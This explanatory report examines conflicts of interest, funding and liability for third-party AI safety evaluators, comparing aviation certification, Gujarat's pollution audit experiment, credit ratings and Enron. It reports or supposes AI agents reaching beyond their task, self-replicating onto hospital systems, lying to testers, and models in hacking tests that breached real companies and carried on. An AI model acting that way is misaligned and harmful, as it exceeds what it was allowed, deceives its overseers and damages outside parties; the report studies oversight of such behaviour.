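In June 2026, Amodei proposed modelling AI regulation on agencies like the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies American aircraft. The FAA can refuse to approve an unsafe aeroplane, but it has never had enough engineers to check every part of one, so it delegates much of the checking. At Boeing, the company's own employees did this work and were supposed to act on the agency's behalf. Under the IVO model, the checkers would not work for the company they check.

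The 737 MAX had new software, called MCAS, that could push the aircraft's nose down without any action by the pilots. Boeing made MCAS more powerful during development and let it act at lower speeds. The version Boeing certified could also activate based on a single sensor's reading. In October 2018 and March 2019, faulty readings triggered MCAS on two flights, and both aircraft crashed, killing a total of 346 people.

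Investigators found that key FAA officials had not understood how MCAS had changed. Boeing had not fully informed them, and the FAA had delegated most of the certification work. According to the Transportation Department's inspector general, the agency initially delegated 28 of the aircraft's 87 certification plans to Boeing, and by November 2016 had delegated 79 of 91. A few dozen FAA staff oversaw about 1,500 Boeing employees who held delegated authority. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39 per cent of respondents said they had experienced undue pressure.

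Independent auditors would have removed one cause of the failure, because their careers would not have depended on Boeing. But the FAA also no longer knew enough about the aircraft to ask about the right system, and independent auditors would not have fixed that. Congress tried to correct both problems in 2020. It gave the FAA a say in choosing the manufacturers' employees who act on its behalf, and barred the agency from delegating certain findings about critical design features until it had checked the assumptions about how pilots would respond.

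An AI regulator could adopt a similar rule and conduct the first review of anything unfamiliar, such as a model far better than its predecessor at copying itself or a new way of monitoring agents. Licensed auditors would handle the rest. The regulator would need people who do technical work themselves, because officials who only read auditors' reports would struggle to tell a weak test of self-replication from a strong one. A government testing institute such as AISI could provide these people, and could repeat a sample of the auditors' tests without telling the auditors which ones.

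## Who pays, chooses and employs the evaluator

A licence certifies that an auditor is competent, but it doesn't change who hires or rehires the auditor. In most audit markets, the audited company makes both decisions. In *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) wrote that in every market they knew of, the audited party hired its auditor directly. They also ran the best experiment so far on what happens when someone else does the hiring. AI evaluators work under a similar arrangement, except that many need access from the developer more than they need its money.

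### How a finding can shift without fraud

Suppose an evaluator runs 300 tests of an agent, and in four of them the agent sends requests to a part of the network not included in its task description. She can't tell whether the agent was trying to escape or following a badly written instruction. She has to decide whether to call the four runs attempted escapes, whether to spend another week on them, and whether to put them in the summary or an appendix. Several answers are defensible, so a bias could change her report without making any sentence in it false.

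If her employer charges a flat fee, the extra week reduces its profit, which is a reason to stop early. Hoping to be hired again is a reason to choose the appendix, because a firm known for highlighting ambiguous results may lose the next contract to one that doesn't. Brundage and colleagues see the same pressure on evaluators who mainly want access to future models. They add that hostile press coverage of a safety problem could lead evaluators to soften their conclusions.

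Shares in the developer would give her a personal stake. Koivula and Tlaie note that some evaluators will come from AI companies and usually can't sell their shares for some time. If she holds $1 million in shares and a damning report would cut their value by 2 per cent, using the appendix would save her $20,000. Promising to give the shares to charity would remove most of her personal gain, but she would probably still want the charity to get more.

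If the evaluator's firm also does consulting work for the developer, her colleagues may have designed the monitoring system that missed the four runs, and a harsh report would then criticise her own firm. If she would like to work at the developer, she may also avoid annoying people there, even if nobody has offered her a job.

Friendships are harder to regulate. Few people work on AI safety, so an evaluator may well have studied or worked with the developer's safety staff. If a former colleague tells her that the four runs came from a configuration error, which may be true, she is inclined to believe him and check less.

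Funders can push in the other direction. A charity set up to prevent AI catastrophes may find alarming results more interesting than dull ones, and an evaluator who depends on its grants might move the four runs up to the summary. An evaluator can therefore be independent of every developer and still have a reason to favour some results over others.

### The Gujarat experiment

Since 1996 the Indian state of Gujarat has required its most polluting plants to submit a yearly environmental audit. Each plant in the experiment chose and paid a private firm to do the audit. Auditors visited three times a year, measured air and water pollution, and sent a report to the plant and the state's pollution regulator. The scheme had safeguards on paper. The regulator recertified audit teams every two years, no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and a firm that filed inaccurate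 reports could lose its certificate.

But auditors and plants told the researchers that a plant could buy a report for as little as 10,000 to 15,000 rupees, or about $200 to $300. Plants that disclosed their payments had paid about 24,000 rupees on average. The researchers estimated that a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind in the sample, cost about 40,000 rupees. At those prices, some auditors can't have taken all the measurements they reported.

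Duflo and colleagues worked with the regulator on 473 plants in the regions of Ahmedabad and Surat. In 2009 they randomly placed about half of the plants under a new system for two years and left the rest under the old one. The new system had four parts:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept it.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and leave a modest profit.
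- Staff from independent engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20 per cent of the readings, typically about ten days after the audit.
- In the second year, auditors' pay depended on how closely their readings matched these backchecks. The least accurate quarter got 35,000 rupees per audit and the most accurate half got 52,500.

Towards the end of the second year, the colleges also checked a sample of plants still under the old system, without warning the auditors. The auditors had reported that 93 per cent of these plants met the legal limit for particulates, the soot and dust from boiler chimneys, but the colleges found that 59 per cent exceeded it. The auditors had mostly reported figures slightly below the limit, which were probably less likely to attract attention than much lower ones.

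| Result in the second year | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| False passes, all pollutants | About 29% of readings | About 5% of readings |
| Particulates just under the limit, according to auditors | 73% | 39% |
| Particulates just under the limit, according to backchecks | 19% | 14% |

Under the new system, in which plants did not pay their auditors, false passes fell by about 80 per cent, although auditors still reported too many readings just under the limit. In the second year, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked under both systems. These same firms reported more violations when the plant did not pay them, so the result can't be explained by the new system attracting firms that were more honest.

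About six months after the last audits, average pollution was also 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants under the new system than at plants under the old one. (A standard deviation measures how widely readings spread around their average.) A few extremely dirty plants under the old system account for part of the gap, and capping the top 1 per cent of readings reduces it to 0.11. The researchers think the extreme readings are genuine, because those plants had long records of violations.

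The improvement was mainly in water pollution and came almost entirely from the worst polluters. The share of readings within the legal limit rose by less than three percentage points, which could be due to chance. This is probably because honest audits changed what plants did only where the regulator was likely to respond severely to a bad result. The regulator threatened closure or cut off power in over 70 per cent of cases where a plant polluted at more than ten times the limit, but in under 10 per cent of cases where a plant was over the limit by a factor of less than one and a half.

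The researchers introduced the changes as a package, so they can't say how much each part contributed. They think the parts depend on one another. Auditors could take the higher pay without doing better work if nobody rechecked it, and rechecking would do little if plants could still choose the most lenient firm. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy payments began, which suggests that the payments helped, but they began at the same time for every plant under the new system, so this evidence is weaker than the rest. The experiment also lasted only two years, and over a longer period the people doing the backchecks might have started colluding with the auditors.

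### Bond ratings and Enron

Companies that sell bonds usually pay an agency to rate the bonds' risk. Before the 2008 financial crisis, sellers could in effect shop for the rating they wanted, even though a few large agencies dominated the market and each had a reputation to protect. Caroline Siegel-Singh of the Federation of American Scientists told Jefferson Public Radio that AI audits could repeat this mistake.

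Duflo and colleagues cite two 2011 studies suggesting that reputation was not enough. Griffin and Tang compared two teams at a single agency that judged the same complex bonds, built out of other debts. The team that monitored existing ratings was more accurate than the team closer to the business side, so the agency had the expertise to do better. The gap between the teams' judgements also predicted later downgrades. Strobl and Xia compared an agency paid by bond issuers with one paid by investors, and found that their ratings of the same companies differed more where the issuer-paid agency had more business at stake. Neither study was an experiment, but both fit what happened in Gujarat.

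In 2008 New York's attorney general, Andrew Cuomo, got the credit rating agencies to agree to charge for ratings up front. Issuers could no longer withhold payment because they disliked a rating, but they could still take their next bond to another agency. A ban on fees that depend on the outcome, such as California's for its licensed AI auditors, has the same weakness.

Arthur Andersen earned millions in consulting fees from Enron while auditing its accounts. When signs of fraud appeared, Koivula and Tlaie write, Andersen ignored them to avoid upsetting a valuable client. A client can discreetly punish its auditor by giving the consulting work to another firm while leaving the audit fee unchanged. A single collapse can't show how much of Andersen's failure was due to consulting fees and how much to the audit fee or bad judgement. Congress thought the risk serious enough to restrict the other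 services that auditors may sell to companies they audit.

### What carries over to AI

In Gujarat, the same audit firms told the truth more often when someone other than the companies they audited chose and paid them. A developer that chooses and pays its own evaluators therefore can't answer objections to that arrangement by vouching for their integrity. But the Gujarat auditors invented numbers, and nobody has shown that AI evaluators do the same. The risk in AI lies more in judgements like the one about the four runs, which are much harder to catch.

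Rechecking an AI evaluation is also harder. A college could send someone to the same chimney to measure the same pollutant against a fixed limit, whereas two honest AI evaluators can get different results by chance. If an agent succeeds at a task 10 per cent of the time, an evaluator who has it try the task ten times has a 35 per cent chance of seeing no successes and a 26 per cent chance of seeing two or more. Paying evaluators according to how well their scores agreed would punish some honest ones and tempt the rest to copy each other's methods.

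A reviewer could instead rescore a random sample of saved test records, at a fraction of the cost of a new evaluation. This might well find the four runs if the evaluator had dismissed them, but it wouldn't show anything about tests she chose not to run. If she had concluded that a company's shutdown procedures were adequate, the reviewer would have to assess her argument, because there would be no measurement to repeat.

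Random assignment worked in Gujarat partly because there were 42 audit firms in the first year, all doing much the same job. Brundage and colleagues estimate that only a few hundred people work full-time on safety evaluations of the most capable AI, in a handful of nonprofits and government institutes with different specialities. A lottery open to all of them might assign biologists to test an AI system for self-replication. A public body could draw from the two or three groups qualified for a particular job, but each developer would soon get the same evaluators again.

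Gujarat assigned auditors for a year at a time. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments for more complicated work, where an auditor needs months to learn how a client operates. This probably applies to AI companies, though longer assignments also give auditors and clients more time to become friends.

The biggest difference between Gujarat's plants and most AI developers is that the plants had a legal duty to submit an audit. A plant that didn't could lose its water and electricity, but about 30 per cent of the sample still filed nothing in a given year, and some of those plants claimed the rule did not cover them. Most AI developers can turn away an evaluator they did not choose. Even if they let the evaluator in, an honest report may change little unless somebody acts on it, as the case of Gujarat's moderate polluters suggests.

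### Donations, credits and fees

METR takes no payment for its risk assessments and says it has never accepted funding from AI companies. Most of its funding comes from foundations and individual donors, and it refuses donations made or directed by employees of leading AI companies. A small part of its income comes from a contract to advise the European AI Office on assessing loss of control. According to METR's *Updates*, it raised about $71 million in commitments in the six months to August 2026.

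METR accepts model access and free computing credits from developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, and describes the credits as significant. According to The Next Web, OpenAI supplied roughly $400,000 in credits for the Hugging Face investigation, which is about 0.6 per cent of $71 million. METR could probably afford to pay for credits when it investigates the company that supplies them, and doing so would make its independence easier to defend. But OpenAI would still decide whether METR could use its unreleased models.

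METR charges nothing but still feels pressure to stay on good terms with the labs. The METR staff member who told California's senate about "soft pressure" explained that evaluators want the labs "to continue to work with us", according to CalMatters. METR has also admitted that its need for good relations affected how it designed and wrote its spring report on four companies. This suggests that access is a greater source of pressure than fees, so changing who pays would leave much of the problem in place.

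Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) says that Apollo generally asks clients to pay a fair market rate, because it wants evaluation to become an established industry. Apollo refuses payment that depends on the outcome, and it takes no other grants or investments from organisations it evaluates or expects to evaluate. Staff with a financial interest in a company do not take part in that company's evaluation. In January 2026 Apollo announced that it was becoming a public benefit corporation, which may make a profit but also has a stated public purpose.

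These rules deal well with equity and with payment for a good result, but not with the pressure to get contracts renewed. If one developer supplied 40 per cent of an evaluator's income, losing that client would hurt the evaluator even if the contract fixed the fee. Apollo's published rules don't limit the share of income that can come from one client. Brundage and colleagues recommend mandatory disclosure of financial relationships, and the share of income from each developer would be a good figure to start with.

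One advantage of fees over donations is that an evaluator with paying clients need not worry about what donors want to hear. Some of METR's supporters, such as Longview Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, finance work on catastrophic risks and might prefer alarming results. METR nevertheless judged that GPT-5.1-Codex-Max added little risk of rogue replication, and that the agents it studied in the spring could not have made a rogue deployment highly robust. These findings offer some reassurance, because an evaluator trying to please worried donors would probably have reported greater risks.

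Other commercial evaluators have closer ties to the industry. Goodfire, which works on OpenAI's training runs, would be in something like Andersen's position if it also audited them. Scale AI tests models from competing developers, including Meta, which bought 49 per cent of Scale in 2025. Scale also wrote the chemistry benchmark for the American government's testing centre. Meta's stake doesn't make the benchmark wrong, but Scale keeps the questions private, so outsiders can't easily check whether they favour any developer.

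### Whether public bodies are any freer

Regulatory capture occurs when a regulator comes to serve the industry it is supposed to control. Duflo and colleagues considered whether it explained why so many readings fell just below Gujarat's limit, since a captured regulator might have set the limit where plants could barely meet it. The backchecks ruled this out because the true readings did not cluster there. The regulator's failing was that it thought the audits were useless for enforcement and reviewed them mostly as a formality. To its credit, it also helped run an experiment that exposed how bad its own system was.

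Industry fees can compromise a public body much as they compromise a private auditor. California will charge its registered AI auditors for the cost of supervising them. If 20 auditors shared the bill equally, removing one from the register would cost the agency 5 per cent of its fee income until it raised the charge for the others. That gives the agency a weak incentive to keep an auditor it should remove, but the incentive would be stronger if a few large firms paid most of the fees.

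Governments also need people who understand the technology, and many of those people work for developers. A secondment, in which a company lends an employee to a public body, brings in current knowledge quickly, but the employee may have to judge a company they expect to return to. Permanent hires are safer, though they may still have friends at their former employer or own shares in it. A government could avoid both problems by hiring no one from the industry, but it would probably understand the systems it evaluates much less well.

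Private evaluators are not under political direction as government institutes are. A minister can't tell METR what to publish, but the American centre's emphasis has already shifted with the administration. Political pressure can matter even if nobody orders a false result, because a director who expects trouble over an awkward finding can classify it, delay it or decide that the tests need more work.

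Governments also want their own AI companies to succeed. The American centre belongs to the Commerce Department, which promotes American business, and Britain's AI Security Institute is part of a department that is also responsible for innovation. An official in either place might reasonably worry that a harsh report would drive away investment or help a foreign competitor. This bias could also make an institute harsher on foreign companies, so its criticism of another country's models deserves extra scrutiny.

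Both institutes depend on access that developers can withdraw, which puts them under similar pressure to METR. The British institute has nevertheless published embarrassing results about models from Anthropic and OpenAI, and its secure public funding may have made this easier. But a developer that disliked such a report could delay sharing its next model. The European AI Office is better placed because it can demand access and fine a company that refuses.

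Public money can create conflicts for private evaluators too. The British institute helps fund METR and wants it to review the July incident in which agents under the institute's supervision attacked outsiders. METR's policy is to disclose any conflict it can't remove, and it should do so here. A reader might also prefer a reviewer that the institute doesn't fund.

### Comparing the remedies

Most of the proposals change either who pays the evaluator or who chooses it.

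| Remedy | Who supports it | What it would not cure |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled fund | Siegel-Singh, Anthropic, Koivula and Tlaie | Dependence on developers for access |
| Compulsory levy | Brundage and colleagues list it as an option without endorsing it | Dependence on developers for access; lobbying over the rate |
| Assignment by a public body | California's expert panel suggests considering it | Refusal, unless developers have a duty to admit the evaluator; political pressure on the body |
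| Rotation | Koivula and Tlaie | The advantage of being known as lenient |
| Cooling-off periods | Brundage and colleagues | Friendships, and hopes of a job later on |
| Several evaluators at once | More than 200 researchers and evaluators, in a letter of September 2026 | Shared funders, friends and blind spots |

Koivula and Tlaie have the most detailed plan for a pooled fund. Each leading developer would contribute 0.05 per cent of its capital spending on general-purpose AI, or about $10 million to $50 million per company in 2025 by their estimate. An independent nonprofit would run the fund, which would both select and pay the assessors. Having the fund select them is essential, because if it only paid them, each developer could still choose the most lenient assessor.

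Koivula and Tlaie's model is TÜV, the German inspection bodies that grew out of an association founded by about 20 entrepreneurs after a fatal boiler explosion in 1865. The example is awkward because TÜV Rheinland failed to notice the industrial silicone in PIP's breast implants. But PIP had chosen and paid its inspector, a practice Koivula and Tlaie want to stop. They also suggest that the Frontier Model Forum, the developers' own industry body, should help start the fund and provide the first money. The nonprofit would need a board that the Forum's members could not control.

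A levy would raise money even from companies that would decline to join a voluntary fund. A 0.1 per cent levy on a single developer's annual revenue of $40 billion would raise $40 million a year, four times the American centre's budget. That would pay for 40 level-two audits at $1 million each, the low end of Brundage and colleagues' estimate. No developer needs 40 audits a year, so the remainder could pay for audits of smaller companies, rechecks and computing power. The fund would probably run short of qualified people long before it ran short of money.

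A levy on revenue would collect little from a new company that trained a very dangerous model before selling much. A levy on spending covers that case better. Under Koivula and Tlaie's formula, a developer that spent $80 billion on AI would also pay $40 million, regardless of its sales. California's panel proposed a surcharge on audit fees to fund public computing, but while audits remain voluntary, only companies that choose to buy them would pay it.

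Insurers could also pay for audits. Brundage and colleagues think this option deserves particular attention because an insurer loses money if it underestimates a risk. This incentive works well for ordinary accidents, but an AI system that spread beyond anyone's control might cause damage far above any policy's limit, and an insurer has little financial reason to care about losses it won't have to cover.

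Assignment by a public body has the best evidence behind it, though it was tested only alongside the other changes in the Gujarat package. It might reduce cooperation. Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, told Jefferson Public Radio that organisations tend to do the minimum when an assessment is legally required, and that assessors then find it harder to win support for deeper changes. An AI evaluator relies on engineers to explain what the records mean, whereas a pollution auditor can take readings with little help from a plant's staff. An assigned evaluator would therefore need the right to interview engineers privately as well as see the files.

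The evidence from Gujarat weakens the case for rotation, because 29 per cent of readings there were false passes even though auditors were already limited to three years with a plant. Duflo and colleagues explain that such a limit may not help because a reputation for leniency also attracts other clients, so an auditor still benefits from pleasing a plant it will have to leave. Three former chairmen of the American Securities and Exchange Commission supported compulsory rotation of financial auditors in 2002, but it did not become law. For AI, rotation would also waste scarce knowledge, since an evaluator might have to leave a company shortly after learning how its systems worked. Rotation makes more sense if a public body or a fund chooses the replacement.

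Cooling-off periods, which make evaluators wait before joining a company they have audited, are easy to require and deal with the most obvious conflict of interest, an evaluator negotiating a job with the company under review. Brundage and colleagues also want people to wait before auditing a former employer, which is the only wait California's new law requires. A year's wait before joining an audited company would not stop an evaluator from hoping for a job there, but a very long wait would discourage good people from becoming evaluators, and the field has only a few hundred of them.

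The September letter asked developers to admit several evaluation groups and give each the same access as the company's own safety staff. A group tempted to soften a finding would know that another might publish it, and a developer that fell out with one group could not easily dismiss them all. This helps only if every group can publish, because otherwise the developer could promote the most favorable report and keep the rest private. The groups may also share donors and friends, which would make their agreement less reassuring.

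Developers could try much of this without a law. Anthropic, which has endorsed pooled funding, could agree to admit any qualified evaluator that an independent fund selects, and to let the fund announce any refusal. The arrangement would still be voluntary, but turning away an evaluator would do some damage to the company's reputation. At present, an evaluator that nobody invites back may have no evidence that it was refused.

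## Who answers for a wrong, hidden or harmful evaluation

Suppose an evaluator reports that a new model showed no ability to copy itself. The developer releases the model, and six months later it copies itself onto a hospital chain's computers, forcing the chain to close its emergency rooms for a week. The hospitals never hired the evaluator and may never have heard of it. Whether they can get compensation from anyone depends on who did the evaluation and what records exist. An evaluation can also fail because its findings stay secret or because the test itself does damage, as several tests did in 2026.

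### A false reassurance

The developer has the simplest legal claim against its evaluator, for breach of contract. If the evaluator promised 300 runs and did 30, the developer can ask for its money back and perhaps for compensation for its losses. But the developer got the result it wanted, so it has little reason to sue before something goes wrong. Contracts for professional services also often cap damages at the fee, which would leave the developer with nothing to recover from an evaluator that works for free. METR charges nothing for its risk assessments, and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that Transluce is taking no payment for the pilot.

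The hospitals have no contract with the evaluator, so they would have to sue for negligence. They would need to show that the evaluator owed them a duty of care, worked less carefully than a competent evaluator would have, and so caused their loss. Courts have long hesitated to recognize such a duty. In *Ultramares v. Touche* (1931), New York's highest court rejected a negligence claim by a lender who had relied on carelessly audited accounts. Benjamin Cardozo, the chief judge, feared liability "in an indeterminate amount for an indeterminate time to an indeterminate class". Liability for an evaluation published for anyone to read would come close to what he feared.

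Courts are more willing to find a duty of care when people are injured. In *Perrett v Collins* (1998), the English Court of Appeal held that an inspector who had passed a home-built aircraft as fit to fly owed a duty to a passenger injured in its crash. But in *Marc Rich v Bishop Rock Marine* (1995), the House of Lords rejected a claim over cargo lost at sea after a surveyor had let a damaged ship sail with temporary repairs. One reason was that the surveyor worked for a non-profit society that promotes safety at sea, and METR could make much the same argument. Under these rulings, injured patients would probably have a better claim than hospitals that had lost income.

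Even if an evaluator owes a duty of care, carelessness is hard to prove in a field without settled standards. A wrong result isn't enough to prove it, because a correctly calculated 95 per cent upper bound will still be too low up to one time in twenty. And if the developer would have released the model anyway, the evaluator's mistake may not have caused the harm.

An evaluator can further limit its liability with a disclaimer. A specific disclaimer, such as a statement that the team tested one version for three weeks without seeing the logs, helps everybody. A general warning that nobody may rely on the report protects the evaluator better but defeats the purpose of a third-party check.

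Claimants sometimes sue the checker because nobody else has any money left. After the breast implant maker PIP went into liquidation in 2010, women with its implants sued its certifier, TÜV Rheinland, and a Paris appeal court found TÜV negligent in 2021. Most AI evaluators would have much less money to pay claims. If hospitals lost $200 million and the evaluator had $10 million of professional insurance, the policy would cover at most 5 per cent of the loss. Insurance may do more good by preventing mistakes, because an insurer that expects to pay for them can require second reviewers and proper records. But the premiums could be more than a small nonprofit can afford.

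The developer is usually the realistic target of a lawsuit, so an audit's effect on the developer's liability matters more than the evaluator's liability. Suppose a developer faces a 2 per cent chance each year of losing a $500 million lawsuit, an expected cost of $10 million. It can choose a lenient auditor who is certain to pass it or a strict one who passes it 60 per cent of the time. If any pass is a complete defence in court, the lenient auditor is worth $10 million a year to the developer and the strict one $6 million. If courts instead examine the quality of the audit, and accept the lenient auditor's pass one time in ten and the strict one's nine times in ten, the lenient auditor is worth $1 million a year and the strict one $5.4 million.

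A legal defence can therefore reward careful checking, but only if judges can tell a good audit from a bad one. California's final law at least lets them make that judgment, because it treats an audit as relevant but not conclusive evidence. Commenting on one leading developer's proposals for regulation, the Institute for Security and Technology thinks that liability for severe harms, without a blanket safe harbour, would give the other duties consequences. It adds that the proposals state this as a single principle, which somebody still has to turn into a workable standard.

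### Suing or questioning a public body

Government testers are generally harder to sue than private ones. Americans can sue the federal government for its employees' negligence, but not over decisions that involve policy judgement. In 1984 the Supreme Court ruled that the FAA was not liable for certifying a Varig Boeing 707 on which a fire killed 123 people in 1973, because relying on spot checks was a policy choice. In 1988 the court let a family sue over a polio vaccine because they alleged that officials had licensed it without required test data. A government institute with no prescribed testing procedure is therefore safer from lawsuits than one that has to run particular tests.

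The British government has no equivalent exemption, but English courts rarely find that a regulator owes a duty of care to individual members of the public. The European Union has to pay compensation only for a sufficiently serious breach of a rule meant to protect individuals.

Judicial review allows a court to cancel an unlawful decision, usually without compensating anyone. It is of little use against AISI, because AISI's opinion of a model neither permits nor forbids anything. The European Commission does make binding decisions, and a developer can challenge a fine or a recall in the EU's courts. A member of the public who thought the Commission had been too lenient would have great trouble getting a court to hear the case. Courts are therefore more likely to correct a regulator for being too strict than for leaving a dangerous model in use.

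When a regulator is too lenient, legislators can demand explanations from officials and hear from outsiders, as the US Senate did when METR's president, Chris Painter, submitted testimony in September 2026. But a committee cannot compensate the hospitals, and it may struggle to ask good questions about a classified test.

| Checker | Who could discover a false reassurance | Who could correct it | Who would bear the cost |
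|---|---|---|---|
| Invited evaluator | The developer; another evaluator with similar access | The evaluator, by amending its report | People harmed, unless the developer or evaluator pays |
| Licensed auditor | The same, and the licensing body if it rechecks audits | The auditor; the state, by revoking the licence | People harmed, the developer, or the auditor and its insurer |
| Government institute | The developer; other institutes; legislators with enough information | The institute or its minister | People harmed or the developer; rarely taxpayers |
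| Regulator | Its own experts; courts and legislators | The regulator, by restricting the model | The same as for an institute |

### A finding that stays inside

Transluce's terms at OpenAI make it possible to trace who would handle an alarming result at each step. Its staff begin six weeks of work there in early December 2026, with access to at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally. Suppose one of them finds that this model lies to its testers in a way the company's own evaluations miss.

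Transluce first reports the finding to OpenAI. If the two disagree about access or redactions, Transluce can appeal to OpenAI's executives. If that fails, it can go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board at any point. The committee will also receive the full, unredacted report. This is a strength because people with authority over the executives will see the finding, although they still belong to the organisation whose model is deceptive.

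The public will not see Transluce's results on internal-only models, because Transluce has agreed to publish nothing about them. It may disclose that OpenAI's restrictions meaningfully affected its conclusions, but readers could not tell from this whether it had found a serious danger. The agreement not to publish covers the kind of model that carried out most of the attack on Hugging Face.

Even findings about a released model can be published late. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, reports that OpenAI wants time to fix problems before assessors publish them. If the problem is a flaw in a monitoring system, a short delay prevents others from exploiting it. A delay is harder to justify when assessors discover that a model misleads its users, because users go on trusting it in the meantime.

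Private hints are unlikely to fill the gap. METR (2026) has six levels of confidentiality and tells its staff not to comment on developers from non-public information. It also tells them not to confirm that METR lacks access to something, because listeners could infer the rest. These rules are sensible for an organisation that holds several companies' secrets, but they mean nobody should take METR's silence about a developer as a good sign.

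Whether an evaluator may go to a regulator depends first on its contract. Since 2016, however, American law has given immunity from trade secret liability to anyone who confidentially discloses a trade secret to a government official solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. This would protect an evaluator reporting that a Californian developer had ignored its own published safety framework, but not one reporting a dangerous model whose developer had followed every rule. California's Office of Emergency Services also accepts reports of critical safety incidents from the public, so an evaluator can report an incident there once it has happened.

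Few evaluators are required to report their findings to a regulator. California's registered auditors report to the company that hired them. Under the EU's Code of Practice, the developer passes the outside evaluator's report to the AI Office, and the evaluator has no separate duty to report. AISI can warn ministers, but they cannot stop a release themselves. A regulator that makes a finding itself can act on it, but the AI Act protects trade secrets in the information it holds, so the public may never learn what it found.

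Financial auditors in the United States have had a stronger duty since 1995. An auditor who finds a serious illegal act at a listed company must make sure the board's audit committee knows. If management fails to act on a matter important enough to affect the audit, the auditor reports to the whole board, which has one business day to inform the SEC. If the board does not, the auditor has one more business day to send its report to the SEC. No private party can sue the auditor over the report's conclusions.

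An AI version of this duty could apply when an evaluator finds that a model can get past its controls, whether or not that broke any law. Developers would be more reluctant to invite evaluators who might have to report them, so the duty would work best where the law requires audits. For invited evaluators, a right to report to a regulator, even if their contract forbids it, would probably discourage fewer developers.

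### The dismissals at OpenAI

Evaluators depend on employees to tell them what the documents leave out. On 1 October 2026 OpenAI said it had dismissed three people who "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures", according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says three employees fired for mishandling ‘sensitive’ info*. The three, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, all worked on safety. Korbak had been the main technical contact for METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack, and Balesni had worked on OpenAI's own inquiry into it.

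Two of the three link their dismissal to contact with outside evaluators. Korbak wrote that OpenAI told him, without details, that the reason was the way he had communicated with METR. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he added, as quoted in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports Balesni's account that the company said it no longer trusted him because he spoke too much to outside safety organisations. He took this to mean that OpenAI suspected him of leaking intellectual property, which he denies. Wang says OpenAI's stated reason for firing her was repeated access to an executive's email. She says she had asked the company nearly a year earlier to remove that access, and had reported herself after opening a sensitive message by mistake.

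OpenAI denies that it dismissed anyone for raising safety concerns. Its research leaders said on 9 October that the three safety researchers it fired had broken clear policies, and that an investigation had found "a significant breach of trust beyond what's outlined in the letter" the researchers had published. The full statement, included in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, does not describe that breach.

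A later Wall Street Journal investigation, republished by Hindustan Times as *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, reported that in September OpenAI was looking for the source of a news story about the design of its Astra model. Its security team asked the three to unlock their personal phones. Balesni says the investigators suspected Ryan Greenblatt, one of the outsiders who had investigated the Hugging Face attack, and asked to see Signal chats with him. Some of the researchers had set their messages to him to disappear. OpenAI said it had not approved the use of Signal, but that this was not the only reason for the dismissals. It also said it had no problem with Wang's email access in itself. Greenblatt denies leaking confidential information to the news site, and the three deny sharing any with outsiders.

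No public finding shows which account is right. Both could be partly right, since someone can do an approved job through an unapproved channel. The three feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal to pull back from METR. OpenAI signed a new agreement with METR in November, so this has not happened, but the agreement is weak evidence of why OpenAI dismissed them.

The dismissals damage evaluation whichever side is right. Korbak says former colleagues are now afraid to talk to third parties. He is not a neutral witness, but an engineer who has watched OpenAI dismiss its official contact for one investigation has an obvious reason to say less to the next investigators. In a letter quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, the three asked OpenAI to "set out clearly how employees may work with external safety organizations". Mowshowitz argues that OpenAI would endorse such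 requests whether it meant them or not, so only its conduct can reassure staff. OpenAI's November rules on which employees Apollo may approach are clear but restrictive.

Whistleblower law offers limited help. California's SB 53 protects employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. They may report a breach of that law, or a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, to the attorney general, a federal authority, a superior, or a colleague with the power to deal with the problem. If an employee shows that such a report contributed to her dismissal, the developer must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway.

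Balesni says he discussed his worries about monitoring future models with a board member and a senior executive, which might conceivably qualify as a protected disclosure under SB 53. Korbak's conversations with METR probably do not, because the law does not list outside evaluators as recipients. An evaluator's staff probably have no protection under SB 53 either, since it covers employees of the developer. The EU's whistleblower rules, which have applied to breaches of the AI Act since August 2026, also protect people who work for contractors. California could close both gaps by naming accredited evaluators as recipients and protecting their staff.

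### Tests that reached real companies

Irregular, a company in Tel Aviv with about 35 employees, builds simulated networks where developers can test how well their models hack. In 2026 some of these networks turned out to be connected to the real internet. According to *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* (Constantin, 2026), Irregular says it told four developers in late July that their models had breached real systems. The developers informed the public separately.

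| Party | When it went public | Its account |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 30 July | A "misunderstanding" with Irregular left the test machines online |
| OpenAI | By 7 August | A wrongly configured environment let its models reach the internet |
| Meta | The week of 3 August | A "misconfiguration" by the independent tester |
| Irregular | By 7 August; fuller account on 14 August | The same fault in its test environment caused all the incidents |
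| Google | By 19 September | The last of the four to disclose; Irregular counts it as the same issue |

Anthropic gave the most detail. It reviewed 141,006 test runs and found three incidents across six of them, according to The Blaze's *This team accidentally let AIs loose to attack companies* (2026). In four of the runs, a model entered one company's database, found evidence that the company was real, and carried on. In another run, code that a model had published ran on 15 outside systems. The models had mostly mistaken the real computers for part of the exercise. People had left the connection open by mistake, but a more cautious model would have stopped.

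Irregular's account of 14 August explains the fault and the repairs but doesn't give the total number of attacks. Martin (2026) reports in *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more* that the company had already declined to say whether other clients' models had done the same. Irregular does accept that the fault lay in its test environment. Anthropic's word "misunderstanding" implies that both sides got something wrong, while Meta's account, as reported in Attack of the Fanboy's *Meta says AI hacked another company's systems during testing*, suggests that the tester was at fault. None of these statements amounts to accepting legal liability, and Martin wrote in August that questions about liability remained unanswered.

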